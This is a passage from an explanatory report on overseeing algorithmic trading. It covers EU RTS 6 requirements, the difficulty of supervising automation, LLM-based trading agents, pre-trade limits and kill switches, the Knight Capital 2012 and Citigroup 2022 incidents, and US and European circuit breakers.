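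The firm's systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. Staff must then act "as soon as possible". The supervisor in the earlier example needed a minute to stop a faulty program, so waiting five seconds for the alert would let through about thirteen sales instead of twelve. Most of the delay is the time she needs to understand the problem, for which the rule sets no fixed limit.

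A market maker that stops its program and cancels its orders still owns the shares it has bought, and someone must decide whether to sell them into a falling market. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to plan how they will manage outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut a program down without causing disorder. The supervisor has to weigh the firm's losses against the effect of its exit on the market, often with little time.

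Whoever monitors the trading also needs to know enough to question the trader. RTS 6 requires risk and compliance staff to understand algorithms and strategies well enough to follow up alerts, and to have enough authority to challenge the people who run them. At some of the firms the FCA reviewed, compliance staff had strong technical knowledge and pressed developers on how a program would behave. At others, they knew too little to challenge much.

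### The yearly self-assessment

Once a year, a firm must review its algorithms, its approval process, its emergency plans and its compliance with the rules. The risk management staff write a validation report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it.

The review includes two stress tests. The firm checks that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Those levels may be too low if the six months were calm, and neither test measures whether a supervisor would recognise a fault in time. RTS 6 also requires yearly tests of the firm's emergency plans, but the firm designs those tests.

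The FCA found that self-assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018, although some firms skipped whole subjects, such as IT outsourcing and compliance training. ESMA now wants firms to record whether they comply with each article of RTS 6. This would make omissions easier to spot, but firms would still be judging their own compliance until a regulator checked.

### Why supervising an automatic system is hard

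In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. They also leave that person the cases the machine can't handle, which are usually the hardest. Baxter and Cartlidge (2013), in *Flying by the seat of their pants*, apply this argument to high-frequency trading.

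A trader who no longer places orders gets little practice, and her understanding of how the market works goes out of date. When the program fails, probably in a situation its designers did not expect, she may have to work out a response from first principles. The more reliable the program is, the less practice she gets, so traders who oversee the most reliable programs need the most training.

People also struggle to watch an almost unchanging display closely for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but someone still has to monitor them. Even an alert trader sees only delayed summaries, such as profit and position.

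Aviation faced many of these problems earlier and has a much better safety record. Baxter and Cartlidge draw several comparisons:

- **Shifts.** Air traffic controllers spend only a limited time at their displays. This would help traders stay alert, but it would not let them keep up with the orders.
- **Automatic warnings.** Aircraft carry a system that detects nearby traffic and sounds alarms at several levels of urgency. A trading firm needs faults to be just as obvious.
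- **Testing.** Aviation has a recognised standard for software. Engineers conceived one aircraft data link in 1975, and it became compulsory in Europe for aircraft flying under visual rules only in 2005. Traders, by contrast, typically introduced new algorithms every few weeks.
- **Investigation.** In Britain, a body independent of the aviation regulator investigates accidents. After the 2010 flash crash, the American regulators who oversaw the markets also wrote the report, and many people criticised it as late and inaccurate.

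RTS 6 has since addressed part of this list through its rules on testing, sign-off and alerts, but it does not limit how long a supervisor may sit at a screen.

The comparison with aviation has limits, as Baxter and Cartlidge partly acknowledge. Aircraft have to queue for a runway, which gives controllers time to coordinate, but trading has no similar bottleneck. Competing traders may also profit from another firm's fault, while no airline gains from sending its aircraft towards one in trouble. Measures that depend on cooperation will therefore be harder to copy than alarms or testing.

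Most of their argument applies research on pilots and factory operators to traders, whom they did not observe. They also report a laboratory study by Cartlidge and Dave Cliff in which people traded against robots in a simple artificial market. When the robots reacted within a tenth of a second, people and robots traded with each other less than they would have in a fully mixed market. In the first round, a programming error made the robots trade at prices far from the market's equilibrium. Nobody noticed during the trading, and the researchers found the error only through extensive analysis afterwards. This is indirect evidence about supervisors, because the participants were there to trade, not to check the robots. Still, the experimenters also missed the error, in a market much simpler than a real one.

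### Inside a careful trading firm

Min and Borch studied the supervisors' work more directly. Besides their other interviews, they visited Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that trades futures with machine learning. They interviewed 18 of its staff, sat in on meetings and read its incident reports.

They apply two theories of accidents to such firms. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are so tightly linked that people have no time to intervene. Automated markets fit this description, because one program's order immediately becomes data that other programs act on. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control were more hopeful. They found that some organisations avoid disaster for long periods by reporting small failures, refusing easy explanations and, in an emergency,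 letting the person who knows most decide, regardless of rank.

Tyler Capital's managers had deliberately adopted these habits, and the firm had procedures to keep bad data from distorting what its system learned, but it still had incidents. Min and Borch say it had probably gone further than most trading firms, so its practices may not be typical. Tyler's managers let the researchers name the firm and hoped it would set a standard for the industry, although Min and Borch report no pressure to flatter it.

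One firm's caution can harm the market. During the 2010 flash crash, many programs stopped trading because the exchange data looked unreliable. Stopping protected each firm, but so many stopped at once that prices fell further. A risk officer could have done her job well and still made the crash worse. The EU's RTS 6 rules require firms to monitor their own programs for disorderly trading, but a firm's risk officer usually cannot see how many other firms are about to stop.

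This is the same link between firms that makes market makers withdraw together, as seen from inside one firm. Min and Borch conclude that better practices within firms must be combined with market-wide rules.

### When the program learns its own parameters

In the Avellaneda and Stoikov model, a person sets risk aversion and the program measures volatility. At Tyler Capital, the machine-learning system learns trading strategies from data. People choose the data, the objective, the limits and when to retrain it, but nobody writes a rule such as "quote lower when holding too many shares".

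Programs that change between reviews disrupt the approval stage most. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) argue in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* that most governance frameworks in asset management assume a program behaves the same way between reviews. They describe a hypothetical hedge fund whose model uses a component from an outside company and has retrained every month for 18 months, though nobody on the team has looked inside it for over a year. Retraining has long since replaced the version that people approved, and the outside company could change its component without setting off any alarm at the fund.

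ESMA lists retraining as a change that should lead firms to consider new tests. A firm that retrains its model after every trading day produces about 250 versions a year. If it treats each one as a material change, it needs 250 rounds of testing and sign-off, which would probably become a formality. If it treats retraining as routine, the version it approved may soon no longer be the one in use.

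One option is for people to approve how a model learns and then watch it for drift. Aldridge and Krawciw want firms to review the objective that a model learns to pursue as strictly as any other risk policy. They also propose an alarm that measures how heavily a program's results depend on the information it reacts to.

Suppose a stock will gain either 2 or 4 cents a share, with equal probability, and a program has information showing which. Holding *w* shares brings a risk penalty of *w*²/200 cents, so the program does best by buying 200 shares when the gain will be 2 cents and 400 when it will be 4. After the penalty, it makes 200 cents in the first case and 800 in the second, an average of 500. A program using only the average gain of 3 cents would buy 300 shares every time and make an average of 450 cents. The information is worth the difference, 50 cents a trade, which Aldridge and Krawciw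 call regret.

The firm cannot see regret in its records, because it never observes what the program would have done without the information. It can record gains and positions. Gains vary by 1 cent around their average and positions vary by 100 shares in the same direction, so their covariance is 1 × 100 = 100 cents, twice the regret. Aldridge and Krawciw show that the covariance is twice the regret when positions change linearly with the signal, as they do here, and is never less than the regret for other programs.

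If the covariance was 100 when people approved the program and is 300 six months later, the program's trading may depend far more on its signal than it did in the tests. The alarm can't show whether the program or the market has changed, so someone still has to investigate. So far the researchers have demonstrated the alarm only on synthetic data.

ESMA relies more on explanation. It wants algorithms to be explainable, and expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their decisions and to cover AI in their yearly self-assessment. CMS notes, however, that many AI tools may not be explainable. The EU's AI Act imposes much stricter duties on high-risk uses. It does not currently class trading as one, but the list comes up for review every year.

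There is little good evidence on how many firms are ready for this. Aldridge and Krawciw report that 88% of the finance professionals they surveyed had no working governance framework for AI agents, but they used a LinkedIn poll whose respondents chose to take part. Their more reliable figure comes from regulatory filings, in which 24 of 75 large American money managers that disclosed AI use reported a formal governance policy. Some of the rest may have a policy that they did not mention, and money managers are not high-frequency traders.

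### Traders built on language models

Some newer trading programs use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to read news and prices and decide what to buy or sell. The model typically takes seconds or longer to answer, so these programs are not high-frequency market makers. They are relevant to oversight because a program that is slow to make decisions can also be slow to stop.

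Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, rated 15 academic designs on whether they could foresee a crash, react to it quickly, contain their losses and recover. Twelve got no credit on at least one of the four. No paper described a way to halt trading without first waiting for the model to respond, so a supervisor relying on such a design would have no separate way to stop it in an emergency.

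Seven of the 15 designs had published code, and none of it enforced a position limit or a stop-loss (a rule that sells once losses reach a set amount) outside the model. None of the code could send orders to an exchange either, so anyone using it for real trading would have to add that part and could add limits at the same time. Individual ratings are uncertain, since those based on the papers matched those based on the code in only 39 of 63 cases. The finding that all 15 designs lacked a separate halt is more reliable than any single rating.

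Wang and Saxena also tested how three commercial models would trade one position. All three sold everything after a single fake headline. They did the same when given the fake press release that in 2000 cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes.

The researchers then simulated a market with 400 agents that made decisions like these. One fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold its whole position in one order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Without fake news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

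A simulated market can't show how likely this is in a real one, where other traders might buy and agents would have different instructions. The number of agents is realistic, though. According to Wang and Saxena, the brokerage Robinhood reported that it had more than 150,000 accounts traded by AI agents by September 2026. In the simulation, combining an automatic freeze that did not rely on the model with hard loss limits outside the model removed both effects in all 15 variations tested.

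## Order limits and kill switches inside trading firms

Trading firms already have versions of the two safeguards that worked in Wang and Saxena's simulation. Pre-trade controls can block an order before it reaches the exchange, and kill switches cancel waiting orders and stop new ones. How well these work depends on where a firm places its limits and how high it sets them.

### One order through the checks

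Suppose a market-making program generates an order to buy 300 shares of the invented company at $20.01, when the bid is $20.00 and the ask is $20.03. It already holds 4,500 shares and has orders in the book to buy another 400. Before the new order leaves the firm, software checks it against a series of limits, which are also invented.

| Check | Limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Within 5% of the mid-price: $19.02 to $21.01 | $20.01 | Pass |
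| Order size | 2,000 shares | 300 shares | Pass |
| Order value | $50,000 | $6,003 | Pass |
| Message rate | 200 a second | 41st message this second | Pass |
| Repeated executions | 500 an hour | 120th this hour | Pass |
| Position, counting waiting orders | 5,000 shares | 5,200 shares | Blocked |
| Capital used by the whole firm | $10 million | | Not reached |

The price collar would catch a misplaced decimal point, such as a bid of $200.10. The size and value limits catch mistyped quantities, and a firm needs both because 2,000 shares cost $40,000 at $20 each and $6 million at $3,000 each. The message limit and the cap on repeated executions catch a program stuck in a loop. Under RTS 6, a program that reaches its cap on repeated executions must shut down until a designated staff member turns it back on.

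The position limit matters most when each order looks normal. If the program got stuck and kept sending the same 300-share order, each copy would pass the price, size and value checks. At 200 orders a second, it could buy $1.2 million of shares every second without breaking the message limit. Starting from zero shares, the position limit would stop it after 16 orders, or 4,800 shares. If the price then fell by 10%, the firm would lose about $9,600. The position limit has to include waiting orders, because otherwise the order in the table would take the position to only 4,800 shares and would pass.

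Firms also have to apply limits at the right point in an order's path. In its 2025 review of ten firms, the FCA found that many ran the checks on an internal server, which stopped orders that broke a limit from leaving the firm. A check placed earlier cannot catch mistakes that a later program makes. This is a particular problem with programs that slice one large "parent" order into many small "child" orders. ESMA wants firms to check the parent, each child, and the running total of the children, so that a looping program cannot trade more than the parent order allows. It also expects them to check market makers' quotes and not to rely only on the exchange's checks.

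### Hard blocks and soft blocks

A hard block stops an order and the trader cannot override it, while a soft block warns the trader, who can then go ahead. ESMA reads RTS 6 as requiring firms to have hard blocks, and it strongly recommends soft blocks with lower thresholds. A limit does not count as hard if a trader can lift it or avoid it by splitting the blocked order into smaller ones. Changing a hard limit should involve the risk and compliance departments.

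ESMA lets each firm choose the values of its limits, and choosing them is difficult. A tight position limit protects the firm but stops its program from buying when prices fall and sellers most need a buyer, while a loose one may never block an order.

Soft blocks work less well when traders see them too often. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, gives several examples in its *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup's London trading business. In November 2020, a trader closed a pop-up about price limits and sent a basket of orders to market. Traders often saw that pop-up, usually because of problems with market data. This time, a software update had wrongly applied client price limits to the bank's own trades, and the bank made a small loss. Three months earlier, internal auditors had found that nobody in the European business checked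 whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate.

Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders also made about 985 changes to the maximum order value in one of Citigroup's quoting systems without the required approval. Of these changes, 31 were increases. The traders did not know that they needed approval.

Even a hard block that works as intended can cause a loss. In May 2018, a client asked Citigroup to move 3,516,027 shares of one company from another bank, which meant buying and selling the same number of shares at the closing price. Each order exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit for a single order, so the exchange rejected both. Citigroup's staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted 2 million shares with no price limit. They noticed the rejected sale, which would have offset the purchase, only after the closing auction had ended. The purchase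 pushed the closing price up, the price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

### What a kill switch does

RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange they use. Firms decide what triggers this kill switch. Some triggers are automatic, such as a loss limit or a cap on repeated executions, and others depend on a person's decision. Firms also choose who may use the switch, but compliance staff must be able to contact those people. Clear responsibilities make this easier, but the FCA found that some firms' lists of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate each one.

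The PRA's notice describes a manual stop at Citigroup in May 2021, after one of its systems began sending orders for a single stock at about 600 a second. Staff had earlier asked for the removal of a duplicate check, and a software bug had also switched off the controls on repeated orders, volume and price. Citigroup's own monitoring relied on those controls to raise the alarm, so it detected nothing. The exchange noticed at 14:27. An IT team then got approval from a trading desk and cancelled the parent order by hand, which ended the stream by 14:45. By then the system had generated 1,066,493 orders. At 600 a second that takes about 30 minutes, so the fault had probably been running for about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed it and continued for up to 18 more.

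A useful kill switch has to cancel a program's waiting orders and cut the program off from the exchange, so that it can't keep sending new ones. The firm must also know which program sent each order. Otherwise it may have to stop all its programs to be sure of stopping the faulty one.

A kill switch cannot undo trades. Suppose a firm has bought $10 million of shares in a fund that tracks a stock index and is selling index futures to hedge against a fall. It has sold $6 million of futures when someone presses the switch, which cancels the remaining futures orders. The firm now has $4 million of unhedged shares and would lose $80,000 if the index fell 2%. If the switch covered only the fund's shares, the futures program could finish the hedge, but a fault that affected both programs would continue in the futures market. The firm has to decide in advance what the switch covers.

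When a firm stops trading, its bids also disappear, which can deepen a crash if many firms stop together, as in 2010. The firm must decide separately when to restart, and monitor that too. In 2018, Citigroup's internal auditors warned that weaknesses in its electronic share trading could leave it unable to monitor kill-switch activations and restarts effectively.

### Switches held by exchanges and brokers

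A firm's own switch may fail along with the rest of its systems, so exchanges have switches too. EU rules require an exchange to be able to cancel a member's waiting orders when the member cannot cancel them itself and asks the exchange to, when the book contains duplicate orders sent by mistake, or after a suspension. Some exchanges also let the clearing firm, which guarantees a trader's deals, cut the trader off.

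When clients send orders through a broker's connection, ESMA expects the broker to run its own pre-trade controls, separate from the client's, and to keep sole authority over their settings. The broker must also be able to stop the client's orders altogether.

Many exchanges offer cancel-on-disconnect. The firm's computer and the exchange send each other "heartbeat" messages, and if the firm's messages stop, the exchange cancels the firm's waiting orders. This protects a market maker that has lost its connection from trades against its old quotes. A brief network fault can also trigger the cancellation, and the firm then loses its places in the queue and may be left with a half-finished hedge. Cancel-on-disconnect does not stop a faulty program that stays connected.

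### What regulators require

American and European regulators divide these duties differently.

| Rule | Who must comply | Order limits | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted 2010 | Brokers and dealers with direct access to exchanges | Block erroneous orders and those above credit or capital thresholds | Not mentioned |
| RTS 6, Articles 12 and 15 | EU and UK firms that trade algorithmically | Price, value, volume, message and repetition limits, plus market and credit risk limits | Required |
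| CFTC risk principles, 2020 | Futures exchanges | Pre-trade controls on all electronic orders | Left to the exchange |

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm, explains Rule 15c3-5. The rule requires brokers and dealers to add up their exposure across the whole firm and block orders that would push it past a preset threshold. They must also block orders that have an unreasonable price or size or appear to be duplicates. They must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

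The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, proposed detailed controls for trading firms in a rule called Regulation AT. It withdrew the proposal in 2020 and instead adopted three principles for exchanges, leaving each exchange to work out the details. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions caused by electronic trading, apply their own pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and promptly report significant disruptions to the CFTC.

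ESMA's 2026 briefing grew out of a joint review by EU regulators in 2024, after the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. Most firms in the review had pre-trade controls, but their methods differed and were not always robust.

In Britain, the FCA found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms it reviewed in 2025, and most firms adjusted them to the type of algorithm and asset. But some had not clearly recorded who owned the controls, and some compliance staff had little oversight of them and a weak understanding of how they worked. The FCA asked two firms for attestations, formal assurances about meeting the requirements, according to its response to an information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

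Ten firms is a small sample, and a review of this kind relies heavily on what firms submit. A year before Knight Capital's accident, its staff had also concluded that its controls met the rules.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker and market maker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. The following account comes from the SEC's order, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

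Knight's order router, SMARS, received parent orders from the firm's other systems and sent child orders to exchanges. In July 2012, Knight was preparing the router for the New York Stock Exchange's new program for small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused the yes-or-no setting, or flag, that had once turned Power Peg on.

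Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. On July 27, 2012, staff began copying the new code in stages to the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

When trading opened on August 1, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the reused flag turned on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders long after it had filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 small retail orders into more than 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own in 74 others, which it would have to buy back. It lost over $460 million.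 In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

People had several chances to prevent this. A second technician could have found the missed server. From 8:01 on the morning of the accident, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost 90 minutes to investigate.

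Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the systems could not match to a customer order, but they could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise alerts, and heavy volume made its figures late and inaccurate. The router kept sending orders while the technology team looked for the fault. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and Power Peg started running there too.

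Knight's staff could have stopped the router without finding the fault. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so if it grew evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited it to roughly $50 million. The SEC faulted Knight for having no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Cancelling waiting orders alone would have achieved little, because the router kept sending new ones.

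An automatic limit could have stopped the router much sooner. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second. The account where they collected had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to the systems that sent orders. A connected limit would probably have stopped the router within seconds. Even a firm-wide threshold of $200 million would have stopped it after about 80 seconds, with a loss of perhaps $14 million. These estimates assume that the positions grew steadily and that the loss was proportional to their size, neither of which the SEC's order establishes. A check that compared the shares leaving the router with the shares ordered could have stopped it even earlier.

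Knight had some automatic controls. One prevented orders from trading more than 9.5% away from the best market price, but it did not apply to orders received before the opening for the opening auction, which included all 212 orders. Another shut down certain strategies of one trading group when they exceeded profit-and-loss limits, but it did not cover the router's failure. Knight also had position limits for some trading groups, but they did not count waiting orders.

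Knight's reviews had missed these gaps. In 2011, the compliance department and other staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk used leftover test data to set real quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send erroneous orders. In March 2012, the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with Rule 15c3-5, but because of a drafting error he did not notice, the certificate did not state that Knight's controls actually complied.

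Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was under 3% of the trading loss.

### Citigroup, May 2, 2022

On the morning of a British public holiday, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. The order system had one field for the value of a basket of shares and another for the number of units of a share index, and at 08:54 the trader typed 58 million into the units field by mistake. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened to the basket.

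The trader checked the total in a field whose price feed was down. The system used a default price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, close to the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 of the 711 were hard blocks. One of the soft blocks applied to any basket worth over $100 million, but because of the missing price its warning read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". "Wave notional" is the basket's total value. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" over "Cancel all" without scrolling through the list. A final confirmation box then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

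| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Not suspended, still open when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the basket by value. Most of the rest did not trade either, because the algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what it had intended, between 08:56:40 and 09:10:30, when the trader cancelled the order.

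A broad index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes. The crash was named after the Nordic exchanges, where prices fell most. Sales of this size on a quiet holiday morning were probably a major cause, though the regulators say only that the sales "coincided" with the fall. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The people monitoring for such errors did not stop this one. Within six seconds of the start, the trading system raised 284 alerts, one for each oversized order. The team that normally monitored them was on planned leave, and the desk covering for it usually watched clients' orders. As prices fell, that desk phoned other trading desks and checked the news to find out why, but it did not realise that Citigroup was involved until after the cancellation. Another team relied on software that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering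 desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error almost by accident at 09:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The risk system should have shown the bank about $1.1 billion long, a position that gains if prices rise, but it showed the bank $800 million short and the gap growing quickly. The trader then needed three and a half minutes and several attempts to cancel the order. At the average pace of about $100 million a minute, Citigroup sold about $350 million of shares in that time.

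The trader could have stopped the order before it reached the market, having had time to read the $196 billion total on the screen. If the covering desk had reacted within a minute of the alerts, sales at the average pace would have totaled about $110 million, roughly twice the intended amount.

An automatic limit could have stopped the erroneous basket before any shares traded. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and in 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The London desk had no hard block on basket value. Its hard limit on single orders was $2 billion, but the average order in the basket was worth $1.27 billion, so most of the orders passed. A hard block on any order above 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume would also have stopped the whole basket, but in London it applied only to orders that bypassed the algorithms.

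One control that did operate suspended sales in a stock once its price had moved 15%. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5%, and it had not reviewed it since. The FCA concluded that a 5% threshold would have stopped more orders.

Warnings went back years before the accident. In November 2020, internal auditors tested 31 controls in the business where it later happened. Only three were automated, and the auditors rated 61% of the 31 as effective. The PRA had repeatedly raised concerns, and in August 2020 it wrote to the firms it regulates about the importance of hard and soft blocks on large trades.

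In May 2024, the FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA.

Within two weeks of the accident, Citigroup had added a $4 billion hard block on baskets in London and extended the 95% volume limit to orders that went through the algorithms. It also cut the limit on single orders to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%. These limits would have stopped the $444 billion basket but could still let a smaller mistake through. A trader who typed 500,000 into the units field instead of the value field would create a basket worth $3.84 billion, nearly three times what Citigroup sold that morning. It would pass the basket limit, and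 its orders would average $11 million each. The volume limit would block some of them, mainly in thinly traded stocks, but the bank would depend on a trader reading the warnings to stop the rest.

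## Circuit breakers and price bands on exchanges

When a firm's own limits fail, as they did at Knight and Citigroup, the exchange is the last place where an automatic rule can interrupt the trading. A circuit breaker halts or restricts trading once a price has moved too far, regardless of who is selling or whether the cause is a faulty program, a panic or a sensible response to terrible news.

### Market-wide halts

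American exchanges adopted market-wide halts after October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%. The current version dates from 2013 and compares the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, with its close the previous day.

| Fall from the previous close | Index level, if it closed at 5,000 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | All US stock trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
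| 13% | 4,350 | The same again |
| 20% | 4,000 | Trading stops for the rest of the day, whatever the time |

The first two levels can each be triggered only once a day. If the index falls 7% at 11:00, trading halts until 11:15, and the index can then stay down about 7% all afternoon without another halt. Only declines trigger the rule, and because they are measured from the previous close, a five-hour slide triggers it just as a five-minute plunge does.

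### Bands for a single stock

A single share can collapse while the index barely moves, as many did in the flash crash of May 2010. The exchanges responded with the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) plan, which the SEC approved as a pilot in 2012 and made permanent in 2019. The plan sets a lower and an upper price band around each stock's recent price and forbids trades outside them. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes how the bands are calculated.

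If a large company's shares have traded at around $100 for the past five minutes, the reference price is the average price of those trades, $100. The price band is set as a percentage above and below the reference price, and that percentage depends on the type of stock.

| Previous closing price | Tier 1: S&P 500 and Russell 1000 companies, and the more heavily traded funds | Tier 2: nearly all other stocks and funds |
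|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

This company is in Tier 1, so its bands are $95 and $105. The Tier 1 percentages double in the last 25 minutes of the day, which would put the bands at $90 and $110.

The bands follow the price in steps. A new reference price replaces the old one only if at least 30 seconds have passed and the two differ by 1% or more. If the five-minute average slips to $99.40, the bands stay where they are, but if it slips to $98.80, they move to $93.86 and $103.74.

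Suppose a large seller exhausts the bids and the best ask drops to $95, the lower band. The stock is now in a limit state. Anyone can still buy at $95, but nobody may trade lower, so a bid of $94.50 cannot be filled. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $95 within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel, trading continues. Otherwise, the exchange where the company is listed declares a five-minute pause on every American trading venue.

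A straddle state occurs when only one side of the market has left the bands, for example when the best bid is $94.50 and the best ask is $96. The listing exchange can then choose whether to declare a pause.

During a pause, traders can enter and cancel orders but nothing executes. The listing exchange then reopens the stock with an auction at the single price at which the most shares can trade.

| Price | Shares buyers would take at this price | Shares sellers would sell at this price | Shares that would trade |
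|---|---|---|---|
| $96 | 4,000 | 15,000 | 4,000 |
| $94 | 7,000 | 12,000 | 7,000 |
| $92 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| $91 | 14,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

The stock reopens at $92, which becomes the new reference price, and the bands move to $87.40 and $96.60. The exchanges' reopening rules also limit the auction price at first. After a pause at the lower band of $95, the price can fall to 5% below that band, or $90.25. If the only buyers were bidding $88, the exchange would extend the pause by five minutes and lower the limit to $85.50, and would keep lowering it until buyers and sellers could trade.

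Because the reference price follows the market, the bands limit how fast a price can move but not how far. If the company's shares fell steadily by 1% a minute, the five-minute average would stay about 2.5% above the current price. Delays in updating would put the reference price at most about 4% above the current price, so the shares would never reach the lower band. After half an hour they would have lost 26% without a trading pause. Most of the slower falls that Bellia and colleagues studied in Paris would not have come close to an American band, and none of them triggered the French exchange's own price collars.

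### European auctions and futures pauses

European law requires exchanges to be able to halt or constrain trading when prices move sharply, but lets each exchange choose its thresholds. Europe has no equivalent of the American market-wide halt. A typical exchange sets two price ranges for each stock, one around the price of the last auction and a narrower one around the last trade. If an incoming order would trade outside either range, the exchange blocks the trade and moves the stock straight into a volatility auction. The auction lasts at least two minutes on Xetra, the main German platform, and about five in London.

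American traders get 15 seconds to resolve the problem before trading pauses, but European exchanges have no such wait, so a single large order can trigger a volatility auction. An auction on one European exchange does not oblige the others to stop trading. Exchanges have often kept the exact widths of their price ranges private, which makes it harder to push a price to the edge on purpose but also harder for outsiders to judge whether the widths are sensible.

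Futures exchanges use much shorter pauses. CME Group, the largest American futures exchange operator, has one for stop orders, which are instructions to sell (or buy) once the price reaches a chosen level. One stop order can push the price down far enough to activate the next. If executing such a chain would move the price beyond a preset range, the matching engine stops matching for a few seconds while still accepting new orders and cancellations, then reopens the contract at one price. The pause lasts five seconds in stock-index futures, and one of these pauses interrupted the fall on May 6, 2010. Another CME control reacts to any price that moves too far within a very short time, whatever the cause.

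RTS 6 gives a firm's systems five seconds to raise an alert, so a futures pause could end before a supervisor sees the alert. The pause benefits people with orders ready to send and anyone whose program detects that the price is now attractive.

Stock-index futures also have price limits. During American trading hours, the limits match the stock market's 7%, 13% and 20% levels, and overnight the limit is 7% in either direction. A contract at its overnight limit can still trade, but not beyond that price.

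### How often the bands stop trading

In 2025 the LULD bands produced 97,195 limit states and 10,763 trading pauses, an average of about 43 pauses a day. Limit states rose by 29.2% from 2024 and pauses by 22.5%.

There were only 11.1% as many trading pauses as limit states, so nearly nine in ten price moves that reached a band resolved within 15 seconds. The figures don't show whether buyers took the shares on offer or sellers withdrew them. Either way, programs placed or cancelled most of the orders involved, because 15 seconds is too short for a person to find out why a price has moved.

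The pauses cluster in smaller stocks and early in the day. About 17% came in the first 15 minutes, which make up under 4% of the session. Shares outside Tier 1 priced at $3 or more had about 65% of all pauses, or between one and two a year for each company. The roughly 1,000 Tier 1 companies together had about 0.4 pauses a day, or about one per company per decade. High-frequency firms supply the most liquidity in these busy Tier 1 stocks, so market makers there seldom face a pause on an ordinary day.

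The LULD Plan Operating Committee concluded that the figures did not suggest any need to recalibrate the bands. That verdict deserves limited weight. The committee consists of the exchanges that run the plan and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, and the main evidence is a comparison of this year's counts with last year's. Such a comparison would reveal a sudden malfunction. It can't show whether 5% is better than 4% or 7%, because nobody knows what the paused stocks would have done without a pause. (A few cells of the comparison tables also contain spreadsheet error messages, although the yearly totals add up.)

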